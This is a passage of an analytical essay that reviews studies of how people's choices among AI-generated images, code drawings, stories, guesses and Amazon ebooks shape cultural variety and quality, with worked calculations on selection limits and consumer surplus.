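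This protection of variety depends on the human share staying large and the human work staying different from the generator's. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tests the case where someone deliberately picks outputs to mislead the next model, and finds that adding a limited amount of real data doesn't undo the damage. The more ordinary risk is that people who supply the "human" work have used an assistant themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't get a reliable human sample of metaphors even by paying for one. Deng and colleagues dropped 22 of 121 participants for spending too much of the session on other screens, to make sure a model hadn't helped. If human work drifts toward the generators' output, the reference in the theorem moves too, and staying close to it no longer protects variety.

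Who makes the picks also matters. The documentation of Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a collection of rated AI-generated images, warns that the raters were mostly from rich Western countries. A model trained on those ratings helped select images for LAION-Aesthetics, which developers use to train image generators. A few people's preferences can therefore shape the options of many users who never rated anything.

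### Captions and pictures with no one choosing

Output can also converge when nobody chooses among the options. In January 2026, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected an image generator to a program that writes captions. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, the captioner described it, the generator drew the description, and the cycle repeated. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents while trying to sell a fragile peace deal, and ended with an empty formal room with red curtains. The pictures drifted toward bland stock images of city skylines, grand buildings and pastoral landscapes, whatever the first prompt and however much randomness the researchers allowed.

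This narrowing has a different cause from the one in Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, where a picture's share grows because people like it and the generator changes with each round of training. In the caption loop, each pass lost whatever the caption left out, and the generator filled the gap with something typical. Neither program learned anything, and no one had expressed a preference for red curtains. The loop works like guided variation, with programs in place of people.

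Ahmed Elgammal, the computer scientist who describes the experiment in Fortune, acknowledges that people also lose details when they caption a picture. To find out how much of the drift is peculiar to AI, the researchers would have needed a chain of human describers and illustrators. Elgammal also argues that the systems pull toward the average even when people write the prompts and select the results. He may be right, but the loop didn't test this. A person who saw the prime minister disappear in the third picture could reject it and ask for another. The records of Artbreeder's users can help show whether people do reject such pictures or prefer the empty room.

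## What people pick among AI images on Artbreeder

To make a picture on Artbreeder, a user chooses one or more parent images, sets how much each one counts, and often adds a text prompt. Other users can then build on the resulting blend. Since April 2024 the site has run daily "remix parties", each starting from a single seed image. Users can remix any image in that day's party and click on any entry to see which images and prompt produced it. The entries form a family tree, and users decide at every step which images to build on.

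Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, analysed 130,882 images from 368 parties held between April 2024 and May 2025. A later review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues mistakenly calls these images "remix lineages".

In DarwinTunes, ratings alone decided which loops bred. Artbreeder's users can like an image without remixing it, or the reverse, so the records separate what people admire from what they build on. But the instructions tell users to enter a remix when they have made something they like, so the data don't include pictures that users made and discarded.

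### Likes and remixes

The researchers converted each image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. They trained a program on the odd-numbered parties to estimate how common each kind of image was, and defined an image's novelty as the inverse of its estimated probability. They studied outcomes only in the even-numbered parties, so that no image helped set the standard for its own score. Novelty here means being unusual for an Artbreeder party, so a dull photograph of a bus stop could score higher than an excellent image of a steampunk airship. For complexity, the researchers counted the segments an image-analysis program found in a picture, which closely tracks how complex people think a picture looks.

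A statistical model then estimated how each trait related to likes and remixes with the other traits held constant. The table gives these estimates, converted to percentages, for a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait.

| Trait | Likes | Remixes |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +4% | −1% |
| Complexity | no clear effect | −7% |
| Distance from the parent images | −1% | +4% |
| Later entry in the party | −21% | −35% |
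| More participants in the party | −21% | +8% |

More novel images got more likes (a coefficient of +0.040) but slightly fewer remixes (−0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.022 to −0.002). Youngblood and colleagues conclude that consumers prefer novelty while producers avoid it. They suggest that people remix simple images because these are easier to change, just as hip-hop producers often sample plain drum breaks.

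That explanation fits the result for complexity, which is about six times as large as the one for novelty. Whether remixers avoid novelty is much less certain. The interval for novelty only just excludes zero, and the model assumes that remixes arrive randomly at a steady rate. If a few images attract a large share of the remixes, as usually happens with popularity, the true interval is wider. Remixers also don't seem to avoid change itself, since images that had moved further from their parents got more remixes.

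The instruction to "keep some aspect of the original while adding your own twist" may explain some of this too, since it is harder to follow with a very strange original. Users may also have chosen familiar themes because they expected them to do well. The researchers had little information about who took part or why, so they couldn't check.

An image's entry time mattered far more than any of its visual traits. An image entered one standard deviation later got about a third fewer remixes, presumably because people had less time to find it. Even with entry time included, the model explains only 9% of the variation in remixes, compared with 43% for likes, so most of what led users to remix one image rather than another is missing from the data.

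These results still bear on the premise that audiences decide what spreads. Likes are Artbreeder's closest equivalent to an audience's verdict, and they go slightly more to unusual images. But an image has descendants only if someone remixes it, and remixes go slightly more to typical images. Like counts would therefore be a misleading guide to which images shape later ones.

### The drift toward steampunk

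Youngblood and colleagues report that images became simpler, less novel and closer together as parties went on, converging on themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. Their estimates only partly support this. Novelty and complexity both fell by about 0.01 standard deviations for each standard deviation of time, but neither clearly fell with depth, the number of steps between an image and the seed. The depth estimate for novelty is −0.003, with an interval that includes zero, and complexity rose slightly with depth, by 0.009.

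The researchers measured how far each image was from its parents, and that distance shrank with both time and depth. This shows that later remixers made smaller changes, but not that a party's images moved "closer together" as a group, since they could still be spreading apart while each one stays close to its parents. The evidence for common themes comes from looking over a map of the images, which is reasonable for noticing a pattern but weak for measuring it.

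A better reason to expect some drift is that, with other traits held constant, remixes of an image one standard deviation more novel than average are only 0.46 standard deviations more novel than average. At that rate, if nobody adds anything unusual, about a tenth of the original's extra novelty is left after three generations. The estimates for time and depth compare images whose parents were equally novel, so they would miss a loss that builds up over generations. Some of the loss may not be real, because errors in the novelty scores also make parents and remixes look less alike than they are.

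Remixes were more novel when their prompts were unusual (coefficient 0.25) and slightly more novel when their parent images differed from each other (0.03). The researchers emphasise the effect of differing parents because it can't be seen in chains where each image has only one parent. Remixes with more parents were less novel (−0.13), perhaps because blending many pictures averages out what was odd about each.

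A rough calculation suggests that people's choices of what to remix had little effect on how novel or complex the images became. If an image gets 1.2% fewer remixes for each additional standard deviation of novelty, the average parent is about 0.012 standard deviations less novel than the average image. Remixes keep 46% of that difference, so the next generation is about 0.005 standard deviations less novel. Repeating this indefinitely lowers novelty by only 0.01 standard deviations, because each generation also moves back toward the average. The same calculation for complexity gives a fall of about 0.06 standard deviations.

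If the parties did converge strongly on steampunk, most of the convergence probably came from something other than users' choices among images, such as the generator's tendencies or the prompts people typed. In their review, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues attribute the drift to both the generator, which makes some images easy to reach, and users, who decide which of those to build on. That is plausible, but the users' contribution looks small in these numbers. Separating the two would require running the same party with a different generator, or with remixes chosen at random.

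### Eight posters in a grid

Artbreeder's users choose from a timeline of other people's work, while Midjourney's users choose from a small grid. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested whether a small grid nudges people toward whatever is in the middle of the range. The title is a little misleading, because they made the posters by hand to control how much they varied, which is hard to do with a generator.

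For each of eight themes, the researchers arranged posters on a scale from sparse (−3) to crowded (+3). A varied grid had one poster at each step, plus a second, similar one at the midpoint. A similar grid had only posters within one step of the midpoint. Fifty people aged 18 to 35, 60% of them with some design training, chose the poster they liked most from each grid. The posters appeared in random positions, so a preference for the middle of the screen can't explain the results.

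People picked one of the two central posters in 56% of the varied grids and 34% of the similar ones, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. When asked which poster best represented the set, they chose a central one 66% of the time for varied grids and 38% for similar ones. Chen and Jiao conclude that more variety in what a generator shows may not produce more variety in what people choose.

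The comparison between the two kinds of grid is flawed because the researchers counted picks of only two of the four central posters in the similar grids. They list the eight posters in these grids as −1, −1, 0, 0, 0′, 0, +1, +1, where 0′ is the second midpoint poster. If people chose the uncounted pair as often as the counted pair, they picked a central poster about 68% of the time, which is more than in the varied grids and more than the 50% expected from random picking.

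On that reading, the conclusion about variety is also wrong. In the similar grids, about 32% of picks were one step from the middle, the furthest possible. In the varied grids, 44% were at least one step away. People would then have chosen from a wider range when shown one, even though they favoured the middle.

This problem doesn't affect the 56% in the varied grids, which is more than twice the chance rate. Chen and Jiao think it comes from ensemble perception, people's tendency to form an average impression of things they see together. They acknowledge that people may also avoid extremes or settle on an option that looks like a compromise. A simpler possibility is that the middle posters were better, since few people want a poster that is nearly empty or crammed to the edges.

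If people like moderate posters, they got what they wanted from the grid. But if they like whatever is in the middle, whoever assembles the grid can influence their choice by changing the surrounding posters, much as Plott and Levine did by grouping aircraft. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by placing the same poster in the middle of one grid and at the edge of another. If the poster is much less popular at the edge, much of its appeal came from its place in the grid.

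### How far one pick can move the output

Even someone who knows exactly what she likes can move only so far from what a generator normally makes. Call the probability that the generator produces some image p, and the probability that she ends up with that image after picking from n images q. She can't pick an image she doesn't see, and the chance that it is among the n is at most n × p. Therefore

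**q ≤ n × p**

Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, proves that picking one of four images, by any method, can make an image at most four times as likely. If the generator makes a certain kind of picture once in 1,000 tries, even a user who wants only that kind will find one in a grid of four about 0.4% of the time.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the overall shift as the average natural logarithm of q/p over the images she picks. Since q/p never exceeds n, the divergence is at most ln n, which for four images is 1.39 nats (the unit for divergence with natural logarithms).

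People who always take their favourite don't reach that ceiling. Suppose no two images are equally appealing, and give each image a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the generator's output that it beats. The chance that all n images rank below u is uⁿ, so the favourite has a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the favourites gives

**shift = ln n − (n − 1)/n**

For four images the shift is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats, which means the favourites become, on a geometric average, about 1.9 times as likely as before.

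| Images shown | Ceiling for any rule (nats) | Shift from taking the favourite (nats) | Chance the favourite beats one new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 3.17 | 98% |

The last column is n/(n + 1). If someone draws four images and then a fifth, the best of the five is equally likely to be any of them, so it is among the first four 80% of the time.

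Researchers had long treated the formula for the shift as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two possible outputs, each appearing half the time. A chooser who prefers one of them can at most raise its frequency from 50% to 100%, a shift of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many outputs she sees. When she picks from four, the shift is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

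The formula is nearly exact when outputs rarely repeat. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, argue that this is true of language models because any particular response is so unlikely. But the two-output case matters for models that keep producing the same few ideas, where choosing among answers has less effect than the formula predicts.

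Showing more images is an inefficient way to reach an unusual taste. Choosing one of n images can shift the output by at most ln n nats, so a shift of 5 nats takes at least 149 images and a shift of 10 nats takes more than 22,000. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, studied the general problem of choosing one of n samples so that the result imitates a target distribution. The number of samples that guarantees a close match also grows exponentially with the divergence between the target and the source.

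Vijayavallabh treats this limit as an advantage. A company could start with a language model trained without a publisher's books, draw 64 answers, and let any program choose the best. The probability of reproducing a typical 50-token passage (a token is a word or part of one) is about 1 in 10⁶⁹ before choosing and at most about 1 in 10⁶⁷ afterwards, so the publisher is safe whichever program the company uses. The same limit applies to a user who hopes that choosing will bring out something the model would almost never write. Vijayavallabh notes that no number of drafts helps a model that can't do the task.

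### Adding up many rounds

The limit loosens when each pick becomes the starting point for the next set of images. An image can become up to four times as likely in the first round and up to four times as likely again in the second, so the logarithms add. Vijayavallabh shows that the ceiling over m rounds of n images is m × ln n. Beirami and colleagues prove a matching result for a chooser who builds a text piece by piece, picking her favourite continuation each time. The bound there is the number of pieces times the shift for one pick.

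For rounds of four images, the totals are as follows.

| Rounds of four | Images seen | Largest total shift (nats) | Images a single menu would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 3.2 | about 64 |
| 10 | 40 | 6.4 | about 1,600 |
| 20 | 80 | 12.7 | about 900,000 |

Someone who looks at 80 pictures over 20 rounds can therefore move as far as someone who looks through 900,000 at once, which strongly supports the selection argument. The copyright example also shows how choices add up over rounds. A single choice among 64 drafts reveals almost nothing, but if the chooser already knows the text and can steer towards it, the guarantee for a typical passage covers only 38 rounds.

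The totals measure the distance from where the generator would have ended up after the same number of rounds with no one choosing. If the generator tends to drift toward empty rooms, some of the picks go toward counteracting that drift. The final image moves as far as the table allows only if the picks keep leading in the same direction. One person with a clear aim might manage this, but forty people who each want something different probably won't, because one remixer's pick can undo another's.

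Artbreeder's remixers are far from the limit, at least on the traits in the data. For a bell-shaped trait, moving the average by d standard deviations is a shift of d²/2 nats. The preference for simple images, at 0.07 standard deviations, is a shift of about 0.002 nats per round, compared with 0.64 for someone who always takes her favourite of four. Remixers presumably had other reasons for their choices that the novelty and complexity scores don't capture, but those choices didn't shift either trait much.

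A user would also waste her rounds if she always picked a middling image. Suppose a generator makes variations on her last pick, some sparser and some busier. If she picked one near the middle of that range each time, she would make a real choice in every round but end up close to where the generator's average would have taken her. If she picked the sparsest image each time, she would end up far from there after the same number of rounds.

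## Experiments that separate directing a model from picking its output

Someone using an image generator can pick the best of several finished pictures, or direct the generator by telling it what to make or change, such as asking for bigger ears. Most users do both, so a good picture doesn't show which of the two mattered. According to the selection argument, AI production is harmless even if people only pick. That claim is doubtful if good results also require people to direct the work or do some of it themselves.

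### Drawing animals in code

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, gave the two jobs to different people and programs. Vibe coding means describing what a program should do in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal, such as a panda or a shark, in SVG, a kind of code that draws images. Each chain had 15 rounds, and a typical round went like this:

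1. A selector compared the newest drawing with the previous one and kept whichever looked more like the reference picture.
2. An instructor looked at that drawing and the reference and wrote down what to change.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the code.

People did both jobs in some chains, and GPT-5 did both in others. Another 120 people then rated how closely the drawings resembled the reference.

Chains directed by people and chains directed by GPT-5 began at about the same quality. People's drawings improved over the rounds while GPT-5's got worse, and by the end people's were a full point ahead. People's instructions averaged 18 words and mostly said what to fix. GPT-5's averaged 755 words and mostly described the animal, and limiting it to 10, 20 or 30 words didn't help. Ten people who each ran whole chains alone did about as well as groups, so the advantage didn't come from pooling many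 people's ideas.

The researchers also mixed humans and GPT-5 across the roles. The table shows average ratings for the last three rounds. In chains without a selector, the newest drawing always went forward. The scores for the all-human and all-GPT-5 chains are calculated from the differences Hu and colleagues report.

| Instructor | Selector | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 2.70 |
| People | GPT-5 | 2.88 |
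| People | Nobody | 2.26 |
| GPT-5 | People | 2.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | about 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | Nobody | about 1.7 |

When people wrote the instructions, replacing the human selector with GPT-5 raised scores slightly, though the gain could be due to chance. Replacing the human instructor lowered scores by 0.43 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should set the direction and can leave much of the evaluation to AI. Youngblood and colleagues think the result suggests that people contribute by generating rather than evaluating.

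The table only partly supports that reading. People raised the rating above that of GPT-5 working alone by about the same amount whether they only directed (2.26) or only picked (2.27). However, GPT-5 could replace people at picking but not at directing. The 2.27 comes from only ten chains and has a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.59, so the near-tie is partly luck, but the gain over GPT-5 alone is clear.

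Picking helped by keeping bad changes out of the drawings. Human selectors accepted 34% of the changes GPT-5 directed and 66% of those people directed, and each rejection restored the previous drawing. Human-led chains improved by 23% to reach 2.70, which implies that they started at about 2.2. Chains in which people only picked therefore ended roughly where they began, as did chains in which people directed and nobody selected. The drawings got much better only when people directed and either a person or an AI rejected the bad changes.

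One reason picking achieved so little here is that picks from a small menu can move the output only so far. A choice between two drawings conveys at most one bit of information. Selection began in the third round, so each chain had 13 choices, which could convey at most 13 bits. An instruction drawn from 1,000 equally likely requests conveys about ten bits, so two instructions could convey more information than all 13 choices. A larger menu would probably have helped.

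GPT-5's success as a selector is surprising because it judged the finished drawings badly. Its ratings averaged about two points higher than people's. People rated the human-led drawings 0.68 points above the GPT-5-led ones, but GPT-5 rated the two about equally and preferred its own in early rounds. This may be why its selecting added nothing when it had also written the instructions. A company that used one model both to generate songs and to rank them could have the same problem.

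A small human share wasn't enough either. In other chains, the researchers randomly assigned whole rounds to people or to GPT-5. When people handled three-quarters of the rounds, the final rating was 2.23, so giving GPT-5 the other quarter lost nearly half of the human advantage. The rating was 2.02 when people handled half of the rounds and 1.85 when they handled a quarter.

These results weaken the premise that it doesn't matter who or what makes the variants as long as audiences pick. They provide much less evidence about whether AI can replace people as pickers of culture. GPT-5 could compare each drawing with the same reference picture everyone else had. A song has no such reference, because whether it is good depends partly on how a listener responds, which a program can predict from the listener's past choices but can't look up.

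People's advantage in directing may also shrink. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did both human jobs, its chains ended at 2.25, closing more than half of the gap between GPT-5 and people. The chains still didn't improve from round to round. Developers have released several stronger models since.

### Guessing a hidden word

*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a guessing game in which software did the selecting. Players tried to find a hidden word, such as "compass", and the software scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the target. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and the software passed the best guess from each round to the next player as a hint. Every group therefore had the same error-free selection, and the groups differed only in who supplied the guesses.

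Groups that mixed people with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average best score per round, 87.8, and groups made up only of Gemini had the lowest, 65.3. The hidden word itself would score about 202, so no type of group came close on average.

Gemini stayed near the hint in 99% of its rounds, however poor the hint was. People with a poor hint more often abandoned it and tried something unrelated. In a typical Gemini game, 37% of the words were distinct, compared with 58% in a mixed game. Making Gemini's output more random increased variety somewhat but did not improve scores. Pairing it with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 raised the average to 72.8, about a third of the gain from adding people.

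Perfect selection therefore didn't make up for a narrow supply, which is a problem for anyone who assumes the options will include a good one. The software could keep the best of Gemini's guesses, but Gemini rarely made a guess that would have moved it out of the wrong area.

Mixing mostly helped groups improve faster, though, and all-human groups caught up in the last two rounds. People in mixed groups scored no better than people in all-human groups. The mixed groups' advantage came from Gemini, which did much better when some of its hints came from people.

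### Stories passed between neighbours

Creative writing has no hidden answer, so it is more like most culture. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) placed writers in a grid of 25 positions. In each of 25 rounds, the writer at each position chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Some grids contained only people, some only OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some an equal mix of the two. All began with a story about a man named John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

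The human grids still had John, the cat and the keys at the end. GPT-4o kept little of the original and moved towards dreams, dancing and the cosmos. Its grids lost variety over time, and the mixed grids eventually became more varied. Shiiku and colleagues think this happened because people preserved the characters and objects while GPT-4o introduced new material.

Some of the mixed grids' variety could come from pooling two kinds of story. The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity in wording between stories. Averaged over the experiment, similarity was about 0.18 between stories in the human grids and 0.12 between those in the GPT-4o grids. In a half-and-half pool, a quarter of the pairs are two human stories, a quarter are two GPT-4o stories and half are one of each. If a human story and a GPT-4o story had a similarity of 0.05, the pool's average similarity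 would be 0.25 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.10. Its diversity would then be 0.90, higher than either group's, even if neither group had read the other's stories.

Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) answer part of this objection in a larger follow-up, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*. They ran networks with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents. People in mixed networks became substantially more varied than people who interacted only with other people, which pooling can't explain.

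This somewhat supports the selection argument, because adding AI to a human culture widened the range of stories. But people wrote half of the stories in the mixed grids, and neither study included people who chose among GPT-4o's stories without rewriting them. The studies therefore provide evidence that variety lasts when people keep writing, but not about whether picking alone would preserve it.

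A reader vote on individual stories wouldn't have protected variety either, because it would have favoured the GPT-4o grids, which were losing variety. In the 2025 study, raters who didn't know who had written each story gave the GPT-4o grids 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, the human grids 2.48 and the mixed grids 2.33. The follow-up also reports high creativity in mixed networks, so the conflict between creativity ratings and variety may not be general.

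### A machine's strategy that people kept

The strongest experimental support for the selection argument comes from a study of a strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to earn points by making ten moves through a network, where each move added or subtracted points. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, or 200 per move. The better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 first to reach moves worth 400 each, for a maximum of 2,650.

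People dislike losses, and none of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. A learning program found it after about five minutes of training. The researchers ran 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the first eight players were copies of the program. Everyone in later generations was human and chose one person or program from the previous generation to learn from. They saw the average scores of five candidates but weren't told which were machines.

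In the first generation of learners, 90% chose to learn from a machine, compared with about 38% expected by chance, since three of the eight players were machines. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine. Nine of the 15 populations kept the strategy throughout, and the other six later lost it. In each later generation of these populations, about 30% to 50% of people could also explain it in writing.

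In a simulation that Brinkmann and colleagues ran alongside the experiment, agents got a lasting benefit from the machines when they learned from the highest scorer, but not when they learned from a randomly chosen predecessor. This supports the premises that what spread depended on people's picks rather than on who had invented it, and that the picks served the people who made them.

However, the researchers had to adjust the task to create favourable conditions. According to *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement of the paper, a machine's strategy has to be hard for people to discover, possible for them to learn and clearly better. In pilot studies, people found the simple strategies without help, and nobody could reliably pass on those that required long, exact sequences of moves.

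As in Go, the players also had clear feedback, which most culture lacks. Without the scores, a learner couldn't have known to copy the player who kept losing points early on.

The players also learned the strategy themselves by watching a solution, repeating it, and then using the strategy on networks they had never seen. The machines supplied the idea, and people kept it in use by practising it without further help from the machines. Someone who picks a generated song doesn't learn to write one, and the next song comes from the generator again.

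Good judgement may not preserve people's ability to make things, either. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which students rated design proposals from GPT-3.5 and then revised their own designs. Students with more expertise and creative ability produced better revisions, but how accurately they had judged the AI's ideas made no difference.

### Why people might stop directing

Even if directing produces better results for a group, individuals may have reason to give it up, as in the model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, where people who hand their work to AI win out over those who only take advice. Learners in the model copy the most skilled person they know. They typically fall short by an amount α, and their results vary by an amount β. Occasionally someone does better than the teacher, and the group's skill advances through these people. If N people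 learn from the same teacher, the model's assumptions give

**average learner's skill − teacher's skill = 0.58β − α**

**best learner's skill − teacher's skill = β(ln N + 0.58) − α**

AI reduces both α and β. In the paper's main comparison, people who take advice but do the work themselves have 20% less error and 5% less variation, while people who hand over most of the work have 50% less of both. The results below are for 100 learners, an α of 4 and a β of 1.

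| Use of AI | Average learner compared with teacher | Best learner compared with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Advice only | −2.7 | +1.7 |
| Handing over the work | −1.7 | +0.6 |

People who hand the work over to AI score a point higher on average than people who only take its advice, but groups that hand it over advance about a third as fast as groups that take advice. In the paper's simulations, populations that use AI for advice fall behind at first and overtake the others after 18 generations.

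The result depends on the assumed percentages. If handing over the work reduced variation by only 10%, the best learner would be 2.7 points ahead of the teacher, and the group would advance fastest by letting AI do most of the work. Experiments like Hu and colleagues' could measure the real percentages by comparing both the average and the spread of results when people direct a model and when they leave it to work alone.

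## Readers' choices after AI books flooded Amazon

Anyone can publish an ebook on Amazon through its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, without an editor's approval. Amazon sells more than two-thirds of the world's ebooks, and many authors who use the service now use AI for much of the writing. Readers then buy, rate or ignore the results, so the store comes close to the situation the selection argument describes.

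In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel counted the English-language ebooks listed on Amazon for each month from 2020 to 2025. Authors released about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and more than 300,000 a month in late 2025. In travel, the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month of 2022.

Amazon disputes the tripling. According to the data blog FlowingData (2026), which quotes the New York Times, the company said its internal figures showed less growth but wouldn't share them. As a second source of evidence, Reimers and Waldfogel ran previews of 48,193 books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged almost none of the books from before 2023 and 53% of those from 2025. That is close to the share they would expect if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022. More than four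 in five of the flagged previews looked entirely machine-written.

Readers mostly passed over these books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated readership from the number of ratings each book received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. Books with detected AI had 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average score was 0.2 stars lower. Ratings are an imperfect measure, since their correlation with sales is only about 0.6 even after seven months, but sales ranks show the same pattern. This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that a larger supply doesn't automatically lead to a larger audience.

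Much of the gap comes from who uses AI. In a separate sample from eight narrow categories, more than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained detected AI, compared with about 10% of those by established authors. Among established authors, the less successful were more likely to use it. In 2025, AI books in this sample had 78% fewer ratings than other books, but only 29% fewer than other books by the same author. Even the 29% could overstate the effect of AI itself, because authors may use it only for quick side projects.

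### How much the extra books are worth to readers

Economists measure the benefit of a choice set as consumer surplus, which is what people would have been willing to pay for the things they bought minus what they did pay. In the simplest version of the model that Reimers and Waldfogel use,

**surplus is proportional to ln(1 + Σe^δ)**

Here δ is a book's appeal to the average reader, and Σ adds up e^δ for every book on offer. The 1 stands for buying nothing, which has an appeal of zero.

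If a shop sells one popular novel with an appeal of 2, surplus is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13. Ten weak books with an appeal of −2 would each add about 0.14 to the sum inside the logarithm, raising surplus to 2.28, a gain of 7%. A thousand would raise it to 4.97, more than double the original. Weak books raise surplus this much because the model gives every reader a random personal taste for each book, so at least one of a thousand weak books will probably suit her.

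Reimers and Waldfogel's full version, called a nested logit, reduces the value of books that are close substitutes. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets the reduction, so that n equally appealing books count as n^(1 − σ). With their σ of 0.443, ten such books count as 3.6. They estimate that AI books raised the surplus from each year's new releases by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025.

The σ comes from their research on the book market, published in 2021, before AI books arrived. AI books may be closer substitutes for one another than human books are, as the repeated plots and ideas in the experiments on language models suggest. With a σ of 0.75, which treats books as closer substitutes, the gain for 2025 falls to 3.2%. The calculation also leaves out books from earlier years, which readers can still buy. Including them would make the percentage smaller.

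The main estimate has changed substantially between versions of the paper. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise surplus by "a quarter to a half". In that version, they compared books from the AI years with earlier books, without knowing which ones contained AI. The gains came entirely from the larger number of books. If authors had released the same number of books as before at the new, lower average appeal, surplus would have fallen by 13%.

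| Source | Comparison | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 version | Books from 2023–25 with books from 2020–22 | +21%, or +53% if releases tripled |
| Summary of the paper, May 2026 | The same | about +5%, or +10% if releases tripled |
| Revised paper, May 2026 | All books from 2025 with only those lacking detected AI | +7.2% |

The second row comes from *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research organisation that circulates the paper. The estimate for the same comparison fell from 21% to 5%, which suggests that it depends heavily on technical choices. Reimers and Waldfogel have since renamed the paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), and in its abstract they claim only that AI books raised surplus "modestly".

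The word "quality" in the paper's original title was misleading, because the two economists who wrote it defined quality as whatever gets people to buy a book. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times journalist, found an AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon. If someone bought it expecting reliable facts, the sale would count as evidence of the book's quality. According to FlowingData, the economists told the newspaper that they cared more about revenue growth than about literary quality or customer satisfaction. That is reasonable for a study of a market, but it means the surplus they estimated can support the premise that people's choices serve them only in the sense that people get what they choose.

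### When looking takes time

Adding a book to the sum can only increase it, so Reimers and Waldfogel's comparison of all the books with only the human-written ones was bound to show a gain, and only the size of that gain was uncertain. This is because readers in the model know about every book and spend no time searching.

Suppose instead that a reader opens previews at random. Each preview takes her 1 unit of time and effort, and a book she likes gives her 8 units of benefit. If she would like 20 of the 100 books in a shop, she needs five previews on average to find one, which leaves her 3 units better off. Then the shop adds 200 AI books, ten of which she would like. She would now like 30 of the 300 books, but she needs ten previews on average to find one. That is more effort than the book is worth to her, so she doesn't search, even though the shop has more books she would like.

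Readers use reviews, bestseller lists, favourite authors and Amazon's recommendations to find books with less effort. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes the wider choice as a modest gain "if the low-quality output can be ignored at low cost". Its author reads a lot of mysteries, including many of middling quality, and thinks AI could have improved some of them.

The model could also miss a loss that had already happened, because Reimers and Waldfogel infer a book's appeal from how many people rated it. If the flood of AI books had kept readers from finding a good novel, they would have counted that novel as unappealing, even after removing the AI books from the calculation. But they found that the average use of human-written books stayed about the same after 2022, which suggests that such losses weren't large across the whole store.

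### Number against spread

In *The Economics of Book Slop*, an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors about the paper, the hosts use "shots on goal" to describe the idea that some cheap books can succeed because there are so many of them. How well this works depends on how much the books vary in quality.

If book quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 books will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose a second source produces books that are just as good on average but vary half as much. The table shows the expected quality of the best book from each source, in the first source's standard deviations above the mean.

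| Number of books | Full spread | Half the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 |
| 2,000,000 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

The second source needs roughly two million books for its best to match the best of the first source's 100. That is around seven months of all Amazon releases at the peak rate of about 300,000 a month. Someone would also have to find the best book among the two million.

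A lower average has a milder effect, and it matters most for the best books. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 books from before AI and a million from afterwards, whose quality has the same spread but an average half a standard deviation lower. The 5,000th-best book is better than before, at 2.08 standard deviations above the old average instead of 1.96. On a bell curve, the 200th-best book is slightly worse, at 3.04 instead of 3.09, although they describe it as better.

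The Amazon data show a similar pattern. In categories where releases grew fastest, the 200 most-used new books each month were no better than before, but lower-ranked ones were better. So far, AI has mostly given readers a better choice of middling books. That could change, since no AI books were in the most-used group in 2023 but some had reached it by 2025.

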